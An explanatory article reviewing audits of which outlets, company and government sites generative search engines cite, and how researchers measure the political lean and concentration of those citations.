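# Which outlets generative search engines cite, and how outlet names tilt their answers politically

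## How generative search engines choose sources and how bias is measured

A generative search engine searches the web, writes an answer with a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text) and cites web pages for it. Examples include ChatGPT with search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its links. A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of links for the user to look through, while a generative engine returns one answer with a few sources.

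Researchers study how a system selects the few sources it cites mainly through audits, in which they send it set queries from outside and analyse the responses. They measure how many of the cited pages come from news outlets, whether a few outlets take most of the citations, and whether those outlets lean to one political side. The results depend heavily on how a researcher rates an outlet's politics and what they compare the citations with, so two careful people can disagree about which way the same list of links leans.

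### From a question to a citation

Suppose a user asks whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage. The language model may answer from what it learned in training, or it may search first. If it searches, it turns the question into one or more queries, such as "minimum wage increase effect on jobs". In the next step, called retrieval, an index (a stored catalogue of web pages) returns a ranked list of candidate pages. The model reads some of these pages, writes its answer and cites a few of them.

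Generative search engines often cite fewer pages than they read. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed logs of about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave to real users in March and April 2025. The median answer from Perplexity's Sonar models drew on ten pages and cited five. For Google's Gemini models, the medians were four pages and no citations, and 92% of answers had no clickable source. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed medians of two pages and two citations. About a third of the Gemini answers and a quarter of the GPT-4o answers involved no search, although all the models were running in search mode. These figures will have changed since then. But on identical queries, some models added more than twice as many citations as others for each extra page they read, and Strauss and colleagues conclude that citing depends more on how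 a company designs its system than on any technical limit.

A political skew can enter at any of these steps, beginning with the queries. A model that searches for "minimum wage job losses" will probably get different pages from one that searches for "minimum wage poverty". Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing partisan audience bias within Google search*, found that the direction and size of the lean in Google's results varied with the query. Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020), in *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, found that Americans of different ideologies can use different search terms for the same candidates, but that these differences were too small to produce divergent results.

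The next step is indexing, which relies on a crawler, the program that collects pages. If a publisher blocks the crawler, its articles may never become candidates. If the publishers who do this are mostly on one side of politics, the candidates are politically skewed before the model reads them. The engine then ranks the candidates. When the model chooses among them, it may respond to the outlet's name as well as the text, as models have done in experiments.

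The wording of an answer can also introduce skew. *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) compared the short extracts that Google shows under its links with the pages they came from, scoring both with a list of partisan words. The extracts generally amplified the partisanship of the pages, for both left-leaning and right-leaning queries. Generated answers are much longer and less tied to the wording of their sources, so they could lean further than those sources do, and counting citations would not detect this.

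An outside auditor usually sees only the answer and its links. Companies reveal little about how their systems pick pages, and the logs that some of them return to developers are incomplete. Strauss and colleagues thought OpenAI's logs looked trimmed, because they listed almost exactly the pages that the answer cited, while 7% of GPT-4o's citations were missing from the logs. The near-perfect match between pages read and pages cited is therefore probably an artefact of what OpenAI discloses. An auditor who finds six left-leaning outlets among ten citations cannot tell from the list whether they are there because of the query, the index, the ranking or the model.

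### Rating an outlet's politics

In most audits, researchers give each cited article its outlet's political rating instead of reading every article for its politics. They usually look up the outlet by its web domain. Some ratings come from people who judge the outlet. AllSides, an American company, uses five classes from left to right, and Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating website, uses seven, from far left to far right.

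Other ratings come from the audience. The largest set is DomainDemo, which Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, built from more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts that they had matched to American voter records. For each domain they take *r*, the fraction of the panel's Republicans who shared a link to it between 2011 and 2022, and *d*, the same fraction for Democrats. The leaning score is

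(*r* − *d*) / (*r* + *d*)

and runs from −1 (only Democrats shared the outlet) to +1 (only Republicans did). If 2% of Democrats and 1% of Republicans share an outlet, it scores (1 − 2) / (1 + 2), or −0.33. CNN's site scores −0.132, which means that Democrats were about 1.3 times as likely as Republicans to share it.

Sorting outlets into "left", "centre" and "right" by these scores requires cutoffs, and the choice of cutoffs can change an outlet's label. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, sets them at −0.33 and +0.33, so an outlet counts as left only when Democrats share it at least about twice as often as Republicans do. Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Search as News Curator*, used a similar score drawn from Facebook and counted everything below zero as left. *The New York Times* scores −0.260 on an older Twitter-based measure used by Robertson, Green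 and colleagues (2022) in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. An outlet with that score would be in the centre under Yang's cutoffs and on the left under Trielli and Diakopoulos's.

A score of zero also does not necessarily mean that a domain is neutral, Yang and colleagues warn, because the score measures only relative differences between two groups of users. Democrats in their panel shared an average of 74.9 different domains each, compared with 54.5 for Republicans. Given these averages, a domain with exactly average sharing in both groups would score about −0.16, slightly to the left of CNN.

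Human and audience ratings agree fairly well on the order of outlets. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, is 0.77 between DomainDemo and Media Bias/Fact Check across 2,986 outlets and 0.74 between DomainDemo and AllSides across 189. Audience scores from Facebook match DomainDemo much more closely, at 0.94. The gap suggests that judging an outlet and counting who shares it measure slightly different things.

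Neither kind of rating tells a researcher much about a single article. A left-rated outlet may run a column against raising the minimum wage, or reprint a news agency's report word for word, and an audit will count both as left-leaning citations. Sections of one site can also differ. In the Facebook scores, CNN's money pages are to the right of its main site. Human ratings also record how biased people perceive an outlet to be, which Trielli and Diakopoulos consider a weakness. Audience scores avoid that problem because they ignore content, but people sometimes share an article in order to denounce it, as Robertson and colleagues point out. An audience may also lean one way because of where it lives, so the DomainDemo scores of a local news site in Oklahoma City (+0.297) and one in the Boston area (−0.387) may not reflect the slant of their reporting.

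Many cited pages have no political leaning score. Stanford University (2019) described a study of Google results for election candidates in which the researchers left out social media, campaign sites and encyclopedia entries because a partisanship score would not make sense for them. Credibility ratings are also incomplete. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), which compares Google Search with Gemini and AI Overviews, the ratings covered only about half of the sources retrieved for political queries.

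### Measuring concentration

Whether a few outlets take most of the citations is a separate matter from which way they lean, and the usual measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. With *U* outlets, where outlet *i* has *xᵢ* citations and the average is *x̄*, the formula is

G = (sum of |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| over all ordered pairs) / (2*U*²*x̄*)

If an engine cites five outlets 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 times, the average is 4. The gaps between the first outlet and the others are 5, 7, 9 and 9, which add up to 30. The second outlet's gaps to the three below it are 2, 4 and 4, the third's are 2 and 2, and the last two outlets are tied. All the gaps add up to 44, or 88 when each pair is counted in both directions. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 4 = 200, so the index is 88/200 = 0.44.

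An index of zero means every outlet has the same number of citations, and values near 1 mean one outlet has nearly all of them. The index depends on which outlets are counted. Adding five outlets that the engine could have cited but never did raises the index for the same twenty citations from 0.44 to 0.72. Audits normally count only outlets cited at least once, which lowers the index.

The Gini index can also mislead when the list is very short. In the Google audit by Trielli and Diakopoulos, the query "united nations" returned links only to the United Nations' own website, so its Gini index was zero, the score for perfect equality. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, a study of news in Google's results in Brazil, Britain and the United States, used both the Gini index and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squared shares of all outlets. The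 Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.34 for the five outlets above, stays at 0.34 when uncited outlets join the list, and is 1 for the United Nations query.

### Choosing a baseline

Calling a list of citations skewed means comparing it with a reference point, or baseline. Suppose an engine answers the minimum-wage question with ten citations to outlets that have a clear leaning, six on the left and four on the right. The invented figures below compare this list with five baselines.

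| Baseline | Left share in the baseline | Verdict on a list that is 60% left |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for both sides | 50% | Skewed left by 10 points |
| Google's results for the same query | 70% | Skewed right by 10 points |
| The pages the engine retrieved | 60% | No skew |
| Shares of the news audience | 65% | Skewed right by 5 points |
| Votes at the last election | 48% | Skewed left by 12 points |

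Each baseline implies a different standard for what the engine should do. Equal shares are appropriate if readers should see both sides equally often, regardless of the supply of articles. A comparison with Google's results shows what changes for a person who switches from a traditional engine to a generative one, but it treats Google as the norm, and Google may have a lean of its own. Comparing citations with the retrieved pages is the right way to measure what the language model adds. In this example, that comparison would show no bias added by the model but would leave open whether the index was lopsided, and an auditor can rarely get the full list of retrieved pages anyway. A baseline of audience shares favors popular outlets. Vote shares make sense if citations should mirror the electorate, although many voters read no political news and outlets do not divide up as parties do.

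Real data show a pattern similar to the invented data. Trielli and Diakopoulos counted the articles in Google's Top Stories box, the panel of news links near the top of a results page, and found 3.2 articles from left-leaning outlets for each one from a right-leaning outlet. Excluding unrated outlets, that is 76% left, 26 points above an even split. They then looked up the same queries in GDELT, a database that collects news from hundreds of thousands of sources around the world, and found a ratio of 2.2 to 1, or 69% left. Compared with the news that was available, Google's excess is 7 points rather than 26. This comparison is uncertain, however, because 84% of the GDELT articles came from outlets without a rating.

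### What audits of Google found

Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, recall that observers suspected Google News of a conservative bias in its early years, around 2005. By the late 2010s, the worry had shifted to the "filter bubble", the idea that personalised results would show users only news that suited their views. Several research teams set out to test this idea.

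Nechushtai and Lewis (2019), in *What kind of news gatekeepers do we want machines to be*, asked 168 people to search Google News from their own accounts for Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump during the 2016 campaign and report the first five stories for each. People with different politics and in different places received very similar recommendations. Five outlets supplied 49% of the 1,653 recommendations, and the researchers list them on the Social Science Research Council's site as *The New York Times*, CNN, *Politico*, *The Washington Post* and *HuffPost*. The study covered only searches for the two candidates, but a later one with the same design, *Google News and machine gatekeepers*, had 86 participants search for party leaders and contested political topics. Nine sources supplied 75% of its 775 recommendations.

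The Top Stories audit was much larger. In November 2017, Trielli and Diakopoulos ran 188 queries about current hard news, repeating each one every minute for 24 hours at a time, and counted every appearance of a link. Of 678 sources, the top 20 accounted for 52.1% of appearances, and CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* alone accounted for 23%. Concentration varied widely by query. For "rex tillerson", then the American secretary of state, two of the 38 sources accounted for three quarters of appearances. Across all queries, left-leaning outlets accounted for 62.4% of appearances and right-leaning ones for 11.3%, with the rest going to unrated outlets.

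Human editors also favour big publishers. Bandy and Diakopoulos cite an earlier study of the British edition of Apple News, in which six publishers supplied 75% of the articles in the human-edited section. When they compared two sections of the app themselves, though, they found that the one run by human editors drew on a wider and more even range of sources than the one run by an algorithm.

The evidence on political lean is more mixed than the Top Stories figures suggest. In their 2018 audit, Robertson and colleagues collected results pages from the computers of 187 participants after Trump's inauguration. They found little sign of a filter bubble, and results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top. They accounted for position with a rank-weighted average, which takes the mean score of the first result, the first two, the first three and so on, then averages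 those means. Three results scoring −0.6, 0 and +0.6 have a plain average of zero, but in that order their rank-weighted average is −0.3, because the left-leaning result comes first. By this measure, Google's ranking moved the average page to the right of its unweighted score, a shift that an audit counting only links would have missed.

A larger study by Robertson and colleagues in 2018 and 2020 recorded both what people saw on Google and what they went on to read. On a scale spanning two points, the average score of the results shown to strong Democrats differed from that for strong Republicans by only 0.062 in 2018 and 0.037 in 2020. The gap in what the two groups chose to read across the web was more than three times as wide in both years. The news Google showed tended to come from mainstream national outlets with scores slightly left of zero. The researchers decline to call this a left-leaning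 bias, because zero on their scale does not mean neutral.

In *Audit Finds Evidence of Google's Bias Toward These Media Outlets* (2019), AllSides instead took the Top Stories audit as support for its own earlier report, which had put Google News's tilt at 65% towards left and left-leaning sources. Much of this disagreement is about the baseline. There is good evidence that the results lean mildly to the left of zero, but that lean is a bias only if the results ought to be at zero or evenly split.

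None of these audits could establish the cause. The Top Stories researchers wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that their study "decidedly cannot say" why some sources dominate. They suggested that some outlets may have learned to write for Google's algorithm, that the algorithm may weigh other factors that favour them, and that only Google could settle the matter.

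## News, company and government sites cited on public questions

The audits of Google mostly dealt with news results, where nearly every link leads to a news outlet. A generative search engine, however, can cite any kind of page. For a question about vaccine safety, it may cite a newspaper, a health ministry, a charity or a vaccine maker. If news makes up only a small share of an engine's citations, even a strong political tilt among its news outlets will affect few answers. Several researchers have therefore sorted citations by source type, meaning the kind of organization that runs each site.

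### Two engines in June 2023

Li and Sinnamon (2024), in *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, audited Perplexity and Bing Chat (now Copilot) in June 2023 using queries about climate change, vaccination, renewable energy and trust in the media. For each topic, they took 12 queries that were popular in Canada that May from a service that collects Google's autocomplete suggestions. They chose queries that varied in emotional tone, from "climate change benefit" to "will climate change kill us". Every day for a week, they typed all 48 queries into both engines by hand on public computers on a Canadian university campus, starting a fresh session each time so that earlier queries would not affect the answer.

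This gave 672 answers with 3,448 citations to 355 web domains, about five citations per answer. Li and Sinnamon assigned each domain to one of 14 types. News organisations received 21.8% of the citations, businesses 17.9%, governments 16.5% and non-profit organisations 13.3%. Another 11.7% went to digital media, their term for specialised information sites such as the health sites WebMD and Healthline. Academic publishers received only 3.0% and educational institutions 2.6%, although three of the four topics are scientific or technical.

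News was the most cited type of source, but it had little more than a fifth of the citations. Digital media sites also publish articles, and counting them as news would raise the share to 33.5%.

The mix of cited sites varied greatly by topic. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of Bing Chat's citations and the second is the percentage of Perplexity's.

| Source type | Climate change | Renewable energy | Trust in media | Vaccination | All topics |
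|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 39.9 / 22.6 | 11.0 / 10.0 | 35.3 / 29.6 | 18.3 / 6.7 | 26.2 / 17.4 |
| Business | 0.5 / 4.6 | 40.0 / 43.6 | 15.4 / 25.7 | 2.3 / 10.7 | 14.3 / 21.6 |
| Government | 25.0 / 32.2 | 2.4 / 7.0 | 3.3 / 0.0 | 36.2 / 26.9 | 17.0 / 16.1 |
| Non-profit | 8.3 / 17.5 | 2.6 / 11.1 | 23.0 / 18.1 | 6.7 / 19.5 | 10.1 / 16.5 |
| Digital media | 11.5 / 6.3 | 21.1 / 5.5 | 7.1 / 3.6 | 20.6 / 18.7 | 15.1 / 8.3 |

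Both engines cited government sites heavily on climate change and vaccination, and business sites heavily on renewable energy. The energy queries were a quarter of the total but produced almost 60% of the citations to businesses. Without them, the overall business share would have fallen to about 10%.

"Business" in this audit means company websites, so a business newspaper would count as news. On renewable energy, Perplexity cited about 30 different firms, such as Inspire Clean Energy, and many of their sites carry blog posts and articles on the subject alongside the services they sell. The category also includes finance, investment and job sites connected with the energy industry. The high business share on trust in the media may simply reflect citations of Gallup, a company that runs opinion polls on that subject and was among the most cited domains.

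### Why the engines cited so many companies

Li and Sinnamon offer two possible explanations for why generative search engines cite company sites. Companies publish blogs and articles to rank higher in search results (search engine optimisation), and those pages may then be among the ones a generative engine chooses from. Alternatively, the engines' owners may be moving towards a form of advertising in which products appear inside the answer.

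The first explanation seems more likely. Perplexity's energy citations went to some 30 companies, while an advertising scheme would probably favour the few that had paid. When Li and Sinnamon searched for "alternative energy solutions", Perplexity often named a firm called Alternative Energy Solutions Ltd., apparently because its name matched the query.

The choice of queries matters too. Li and Sinnamon thought the engines had misread the energy topic as commercial, but one of the 12 energy queries was "will renewable energy stocks go up", and a person who types "alternative energy solutions" may well be looking for a supplier. Still, these two queries cannot account for the whole effect, because even if every citation for both had gone to a business, that would make up only about 17 of Perplexity's 43.6 percentage points.

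Li and Sinnamon describe the result as a commercial bias, but they did not run the same queries on a traditional search engine for comparison. Their audit is good evidence that the generative engines used company sites heavily, though it cannot show that they used them more than a traditional engine would have. The 21.8% for news also lacks this comparison.

The 3,448 citations are also not all independent observations, because the engines answered the same 48 queries seven times. Each topic had only 12 queries, so one unusual query can move a topic's figures by several points. Repeating the queries did show that the answers were unstable, because a quarter of the domains appeared only once during the week.

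The two engines also cited mostly different domains. Of the 355, only 26% appeared in both engines' answers, while 46% appeared only in Perplexity's and 28% only in Bing Chat's. This overlap is smaller than one would expect, since both engines ran on OpenAI's language models and early versions of Perplexity used Bing's index. It fits the view of Strauss and colleagues that citing depends largely on how a company designs its system.

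### Other counts of news

The share of citations that go to news varies widely between studies, probably largely because the types of question differ. Yang found that news outlets received 9% of more than 366,000 citations from conversations with real users, who ask about much more than public affairs. Muck Rack, which sells public relations software, found that AI models cited journalism 49% of the time when users asked about recent information, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. That figure may be a share of answers rather than citations, in which case it is not directly comparable with Yang's.

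OtterlyAI, which sells tools for tracking how visible a brand is in AI answers, estimates that corporate websites make up 36% of ChatGPT's citations and media outlets 29% (Tech Edition, 2025). The corporate share is twice Li and Sinnamon's overall figure for businesses. But firms that track brands have reason to ask about products, and a question about running shoes tends to lead to companies that sell them, so the estimate is weak evidence about questions on public affairs.

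### Four engines in 2026

A much larger academic audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), put 712 English-language queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers took the queries from real users of AI systems and kept only those relevant to the United States. They used the engines' public web pages because the answers developers get through a programming interface can differ.

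The four engines produced 2,848 answers and cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 domains. ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 pages per answer, compared with 8.4 for Copilot, 7.9 for Perplexity and 7.3 for Gemini. About 9% of answers had no citations. The proportion was highest for health questions, at 11.6%.

Allaham and Diakopoulos report source types only for the 25 most cited domains, which together received 23.8% of all citations. Of the citations to these domains, 33.0% went to government sites, 15.2% to Wikipedia, 14.6% to academic and scientific sites, and 8.8% to the social media sites Reddit and YouTube. Allaham and Diakopoulos interpret these shares as a fairly strong reliance on official sources.

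That conclusion depends on counting PubMed Central and PubMed, which the US National Institutes of Health runs, as government sites. PubMed Central archives journal articles and PubMed catalogues them, so a citation to either usually leads to the work of university researchers, not to a statement of government policy. PubMed Central alone received 1,078 citations, more than any other domain except Wikipedia. If both domains count as academic, the government share of the top 25 falls to about 18% and the academic share rises to more than 30%, so the engines would appear to rely more on published research than on official bodies.

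This figure is far higher than Li and Sinnamon's 3.0% for academic publishers, but the two audits are too different to show that engines now cite far more science. Li and Sinnamon classified every domain, while Allaham and Diakopoulos classified only the most popular ones. The later audit's environmental queries also came from a chatbot that answered questions using United Nations scientific reports on climate and biodiversity, and its users may have been more interested in science than most people. ChatGPT cited about 20 pages per answer on the environment and about ten on politics, so the environmental queries carry extra weight in the totals.

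Only two news outlets, *The Guardian* and the American public broadcaster PBS, were among the 25 most-cited domains, and together they received 1.1% of all citations. News as a whole must have received more, because it comes from many outlets, most of which would fall outside any list of 25 domains, while research papers are concentrated in a few large archives. Such a list would probably also miss, say, 30 energy firms with a few citations each, even if companies as a group were cited often.

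The rest of the citations went to many minor sites. Engines cited 59.1% of the domains exactly once. Citations were more concentrated for the four engines together, with a Gini index of 0.68, than for any single engine. The index was 0.65 for ChatGPT, 0.60 for Gemini, 0.56 for Perplexity and 0.49 for Copilot. This is probably because the engines cite the same few big sites, such as Wikipedia, but different minor ones, so combining their citations raises the counts for the big sites much more than for the minor ones.

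ChatGPT has a higher Gini index than Perplexity, but its 25 most-cited domains received a slightly smaller share of its citations (29.9%, compared with 31.6% for Perplexity). ChatGPT cited more than twice as many domains as Perplexity, and a large number of rarely cited sites raises the index.

These minor sites affect the quality of the sources cited. In 2023, Li and Sinnamon found that the cited sources included an essay-writing service, a high school biology assignment, articles denying climate change and content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to attract clicks). Allaham and Diakopoulos used a detection program called Pangram to look for AI-generated text in the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract. It classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Only 2.9% of the pages it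 flagged were on the top 25 domains.

The true share may be higher than 16%, because Pangram missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. It made no errors on another set of 200 texts by people and 200 by recent language models. A page written by a language model can be accurate, and the researchers did not check the pages for errors.

Some of the cited pages that Pangram classified as AI-generated came from professional news sites, including 35 of the 78 pages it examined from *The Times of India*. For political queries, Gemini cited more AI-generated pages from this domain than from any other. Copilot cited the most from Factually, which its home page describes as an "AI-powered research tool" that is not perfect. In such cases, one AI system bases its answer on another's output, but a count of source types would show only a news outlet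 or an information site.

Results from one version of an engine may not hold for another. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 614 queries to the web and app versions of four Chinese systems (Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen). The two versions of the same system shared only about half their sources, even when compared by domain instead of by page. The researchers work for a Beijing technology company and focused on brand visibility, so the overlap could differ for political questions. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about audits that test only the web version, as the 2026 audit did.

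### Foreign sources and other languages

Li and Sinnamon sent all their queries from Canada, yet 65% of the citations were to American sources. Some American dominance is expected, since the United States has about eight times as many people as Canada and produces much of the English-language web. But a Canadian who asks about vaccine mandates may get an answer based on another country's law. Bing Chat cited more Canadian and British sources than Perplexity, and it gave more Canadian results for vaccination, which suggests that it adjusted somewhat for location. Li and Sinnamon could not tell how much either engine did this.

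Companies have since disclosed a little more. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate a user's rough location from their IP address (the number that identifies their internet connection) to give relevant local results. Users can also choose to share their exact location.

Cornelia Brantner, Michael Karlsson and Joanne Kuai asked Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in English, German, Swedish, and traditional and simplified Chinese. Traditional characters are standard in Taiwan and simplified ones in mainland China, so an engine that followed the language of the query could have drawn on news outlets from different countries. This is a stronger test of whether an engine prefers foreign sources than a query in English alone, which pages from many countries can answer.

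Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* (2025) reports that Copilot favoured professional journalism but relied disproportionately on British and American outlets such as the BBC and *The Economist*, even when the researchers wrote in other languages. The questions were about an election in Taiwan, for which one would expect Taiwanese outlets to be the most useful sources.

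Copilot relied heavily on English-language sources even when the researchers asked in Swedish from a Swedish IP address. It cited none of Sweden's major commercial news outlets, although these had covered the election. Instead, it often cited Swedish Wikipedia, foreign think tanks and American policy organisations.

Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai attribute the absence to the publishers' use of robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages not to visit, to keep AI companies from collecting their articles. If so, Copilot's preference for English-language outlets partly reflected which articles it could access. This explanation is plausible but remains an inference, because Copilot might have ranked Swedish coverage of a distant election below the BBC's even if it could read both. A stronger test would compare Swedish outlets that block AI crawlers with similar ones that do not.

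This study shows another weakness of counting citations. Almost 40% of Copilot's citations to professional news media named the wrong source, contained factual errors, or both. In 20% of them, Copilot itself misrepresented what the outlet reported. A citation to the BBC therefore does not prove that the sentence beside it came from the BBC. An audit of source types measures which organisations an engine cites, and these can differ from the ones that informed the answer.

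Australian research suggests a pattern similar to the Swedish case, even though language is no obstacle in Australia. The University of Sydney's *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows* reports that Copilot tends to reinforce dominant international sources at the expense of independent and regional media. Koskie, a digital communication researcher, proposes giving AI companies incentives to build geographical location into their systems. Both the Swedish and the Australian findings concern Copilot, so they may reflect Microsoft's design more than generative search in general.

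### Local questions in Britain

Local outlets should have their greatest advantage on questions about a particular town, since few others report on its council or courts. Searchable, a company that sells services to improve visibility in AI answers, tested this in Britain. Waugh (2026) reported the results for the trade publication Press Gazette in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*. Searchable asked 20 questions about each of 100 towns and cities, on subjects such as crime, planning, housing, roads, council decisions and sport. It put them to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and two Google products, AI Mode and AI Overviews. It used 30,000 prompts in all, which implies that each system received each question three times. The answers contained 244,725 citations to about 10,000 websites.

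ChatGPT cited councils or other government bodies for 81.3% of the questions and local news for only 0.9%. Police force websites appeared in 95.9% of answers on crime. Of the 20 sources ChatGPT cited most for local news, the only local title was Wales Online, which ranked 18th, behind several national newspapers, Wikipedia and Facebook.

Waugh also reports that local newspapers accounted for 21.2% of ChatGPT's citations and national ones for 18.8%. These percentages are on a different basis from the 0.9% figure, and the article does not explain how they fit together. The higher percentages may be shares of news citations only, or 0.9% may be the proportion of questions for which a local outlet was the main source. If 21.2% of all answers had cited a local newspaper, 0.9% could not be the proportion that cited any local news. It is safer to conclude that ChatGPT relied mainly on official bodies,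 and that local newspapers had little advantage over national ones, than that local news had almost disappeared.

Searchable also has a commercial interest in the result, since publishers who think AI systems overlook them are potential customers. But its main finding fits the academic audits in showing that the type of source cited varies with the type of question. Li and Sinnamon found that governments received about a third of citations on vaccination, where health agencies publish official advice, and almost none on trust in the media, where governments publish little. Councils and police forces are the original source for much of what people ask about a town, and many of Searchable's questions were about these matters.

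An official page is the best source for some of those questions, such as when a council's planning committee meets or which road the council is closing. But the council's website is less likely to report that residents objected to a development, or that a councillor stood to profit from it. Police websites give the force's own account of a crime. An answer that accurately cites official pages can therefore still leave out criticism that a local reporter would have included.

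It is harder to tell whether this differs from ordinary search, because Waugh gives no results from Google's traditional list of links for the same questions. Councils and police forces may well rank near the top there too. But a reader of that list would still see a local newspaper ranked fifth, and would not see it in a generative engine's answer that didn't cite it.

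## News outlets in 366,000 citations from real user conversations

An audit with set queries shows only what an engine cites for those queries. In Li and Sinnamon's audit, a dozen questions about renewable energy were enough to change the overall results. Yang instead studied 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025, in which users put their own questions to 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9.0% of them to news outlets.

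Yang concluded that a few outlets receive a large share of the news citations, and that the citations show a "pronounced liberal bias". The evidence for concentration is strong, especially for OpenAI, but the evidence for a liberal bias is weaker. Most of the citations went to outlets that Yang classes as centrist, and Yang had no search engine results for comparison.

### The users and their questions

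The conversations come from a public website described in *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A user types a question, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the user can vote for the better answer. Users do not choose the models, so each provider receives broadly similar questions. Differences in what the providers cite are therefore unlikely to come from differences in the questions. The questions are not perfectly matched, because the site added some models later than others.

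The site had 11,650 users in 136 countries. English made up 58.3% of the data, Russian 11.8% and Chinese 7.0%. Among the English questions, the largest topics were technology comparisons (22.0%), market analysis (12.3%) and entertainment characters (10.6%). Yang sorted the questions into ten topics much like these, including diets, song lyrics and battles between fictional characters. None of the ten is politics, and the closest is "news updates". The data are good evidence about everyday use, but left-leaning and right-leaning outlets would probably disagree on only a small share of the questions.

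### A few outlets with many citations

The table adds up Yang's figures for the individual models of each provider.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 22,476 | 14,464 | 27,588 |
| Citations | 40,037 | 68,392 | 257,658 |
| Citations per answer | 1.8 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| News citations | 7,643 | 5,396 | 19,826 |
| News as a share of citations | 19.1% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| News outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
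| Top 20 outlets' share of news citations | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index for news outlets | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

OpenAI's models gave news the largest share of their citations, but they cited so few pages that an average answer had only 0.34 news citations, compared with 0.37 for Google and 0.72 for Perplexity. Yang's list of news outlets is broad and includes the health site Healthline, the gadget site TechRadar, the sports broadcaster ESPN and Screen Rant, which covers films and television. Li and Sinnamon counted Healthline as digital media, so their definition would give a lower share for news.

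Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations, the Associated Press 12.2%, the *Financial Times* 7.0% and Axios 6.7%, so four outlets accounted for almost half. Licensing deals with publishers may explain part of this list. Google's most cited outlet was indiatimes.com, the domain of *The Times of India*, with 4.3%, and Perplexity's was the BBC, with 3.2%. These percentages must be shares of news citations. Yang describes them as shares of all citations, but only 19.1% of OpenAI's citations went to news, so Reuters could not have received 22.8% of the total. Reuters received about 4.4% of all OpenAI's citations.

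Models from the same provider cited mostly the same outlets. Yang compared each pair of models with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models divide their citations among outlets in the same proportions and 0 when they have no outlet in common. Pairs from the same provider scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different providers between 0.11 and 0.58. Switching from one OpenAI model to another will therefore change the outlets a user sees much less than switching to Perplexity.

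Google's news citations are more concentrated than Perplexity's by top-20 share but less concentrated by the Gini index, because Perplexity's list of outlets is much longer. Perplexity's top 20 outlets received 28.5% of its news citations, about 20 times the 1.4% they would have received if the citations had been split equally among all 1,430 outlets. Google's top 20 received 31.9%, about 14 times the 2.3% they would have received from an equal split among its 881 outlets. Yang attributes this difference to Perplexity's long tail of outlets with only one or two citations.

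Sample size probably affects these results too. An outlet enters the count only when an engine cites it, so every outlet has at least one citation. One citation is 16% of the average for Google's outlets but only 7% of the average for Perplexity's, because Perplexity has almost four times as many news citations. A larger sample therefore allows greater inequality, and some of the gap between 0.69 and 0.77 might have disappeared if Yang had compared equal numbers of citations. Sample size doesn't explain OpenAI's result, which is the most concentrated on both measures even though its sample is much smaller than Perplexity's.

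A more serious doubt is whether the citations are comparable across engines. Strauss and colleagues used an earlier release of logs from the same site, whose own variable did not clearly separate the pages a model found from the pages it cited. They therefore recounted the citations, including only references in the text of an answer. Yang's data average 4.7 citations per Google answer and 9.3 per Perplexity answer, close to the medians of four and ten pages read that Strauss and colleagues report. For Google and Perplexity, then, Yang's "citations" probably include many pages that the engine retrieved but did not attach to any sentence. OpenAI's list is shorter and may be more selective for that reason alone, which could explain some of its higher concentration.

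### How far the citations lean left

Yang rated the outlets with DomainDemo's audience scores, which covered 98.6% of the news citations.

| Share of rated news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Centre | 85.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Right-leaning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

(Yang's text has the centre figures for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but Google's shares would then add up to 102.3% and Perplexity's to 97.6%.)

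The best evidence for a liberal bias is that right-leaning outlets received only about 300 of the 32,865 news citations. Perplexity cited left-leaning outlets about 20 times as often as right-leaning ones, Google 33 times as often and OpenAI 48 times as often. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Yang also notes that left-leaning and centre outlets together make up over 98% of the citations. This is weak evidence of a left lean, because an engine that cited only centrist outlets would score 100%. Roughly three quarters of Google's and Perplexity's news citations went to centrist outlets, as did more than four fifths of OpenAI's. OpenAI's models have the most lopsided ratio of left to right but also the smallest left-leaning share, so they are the most biased of the three by ratio and the least biased by share.

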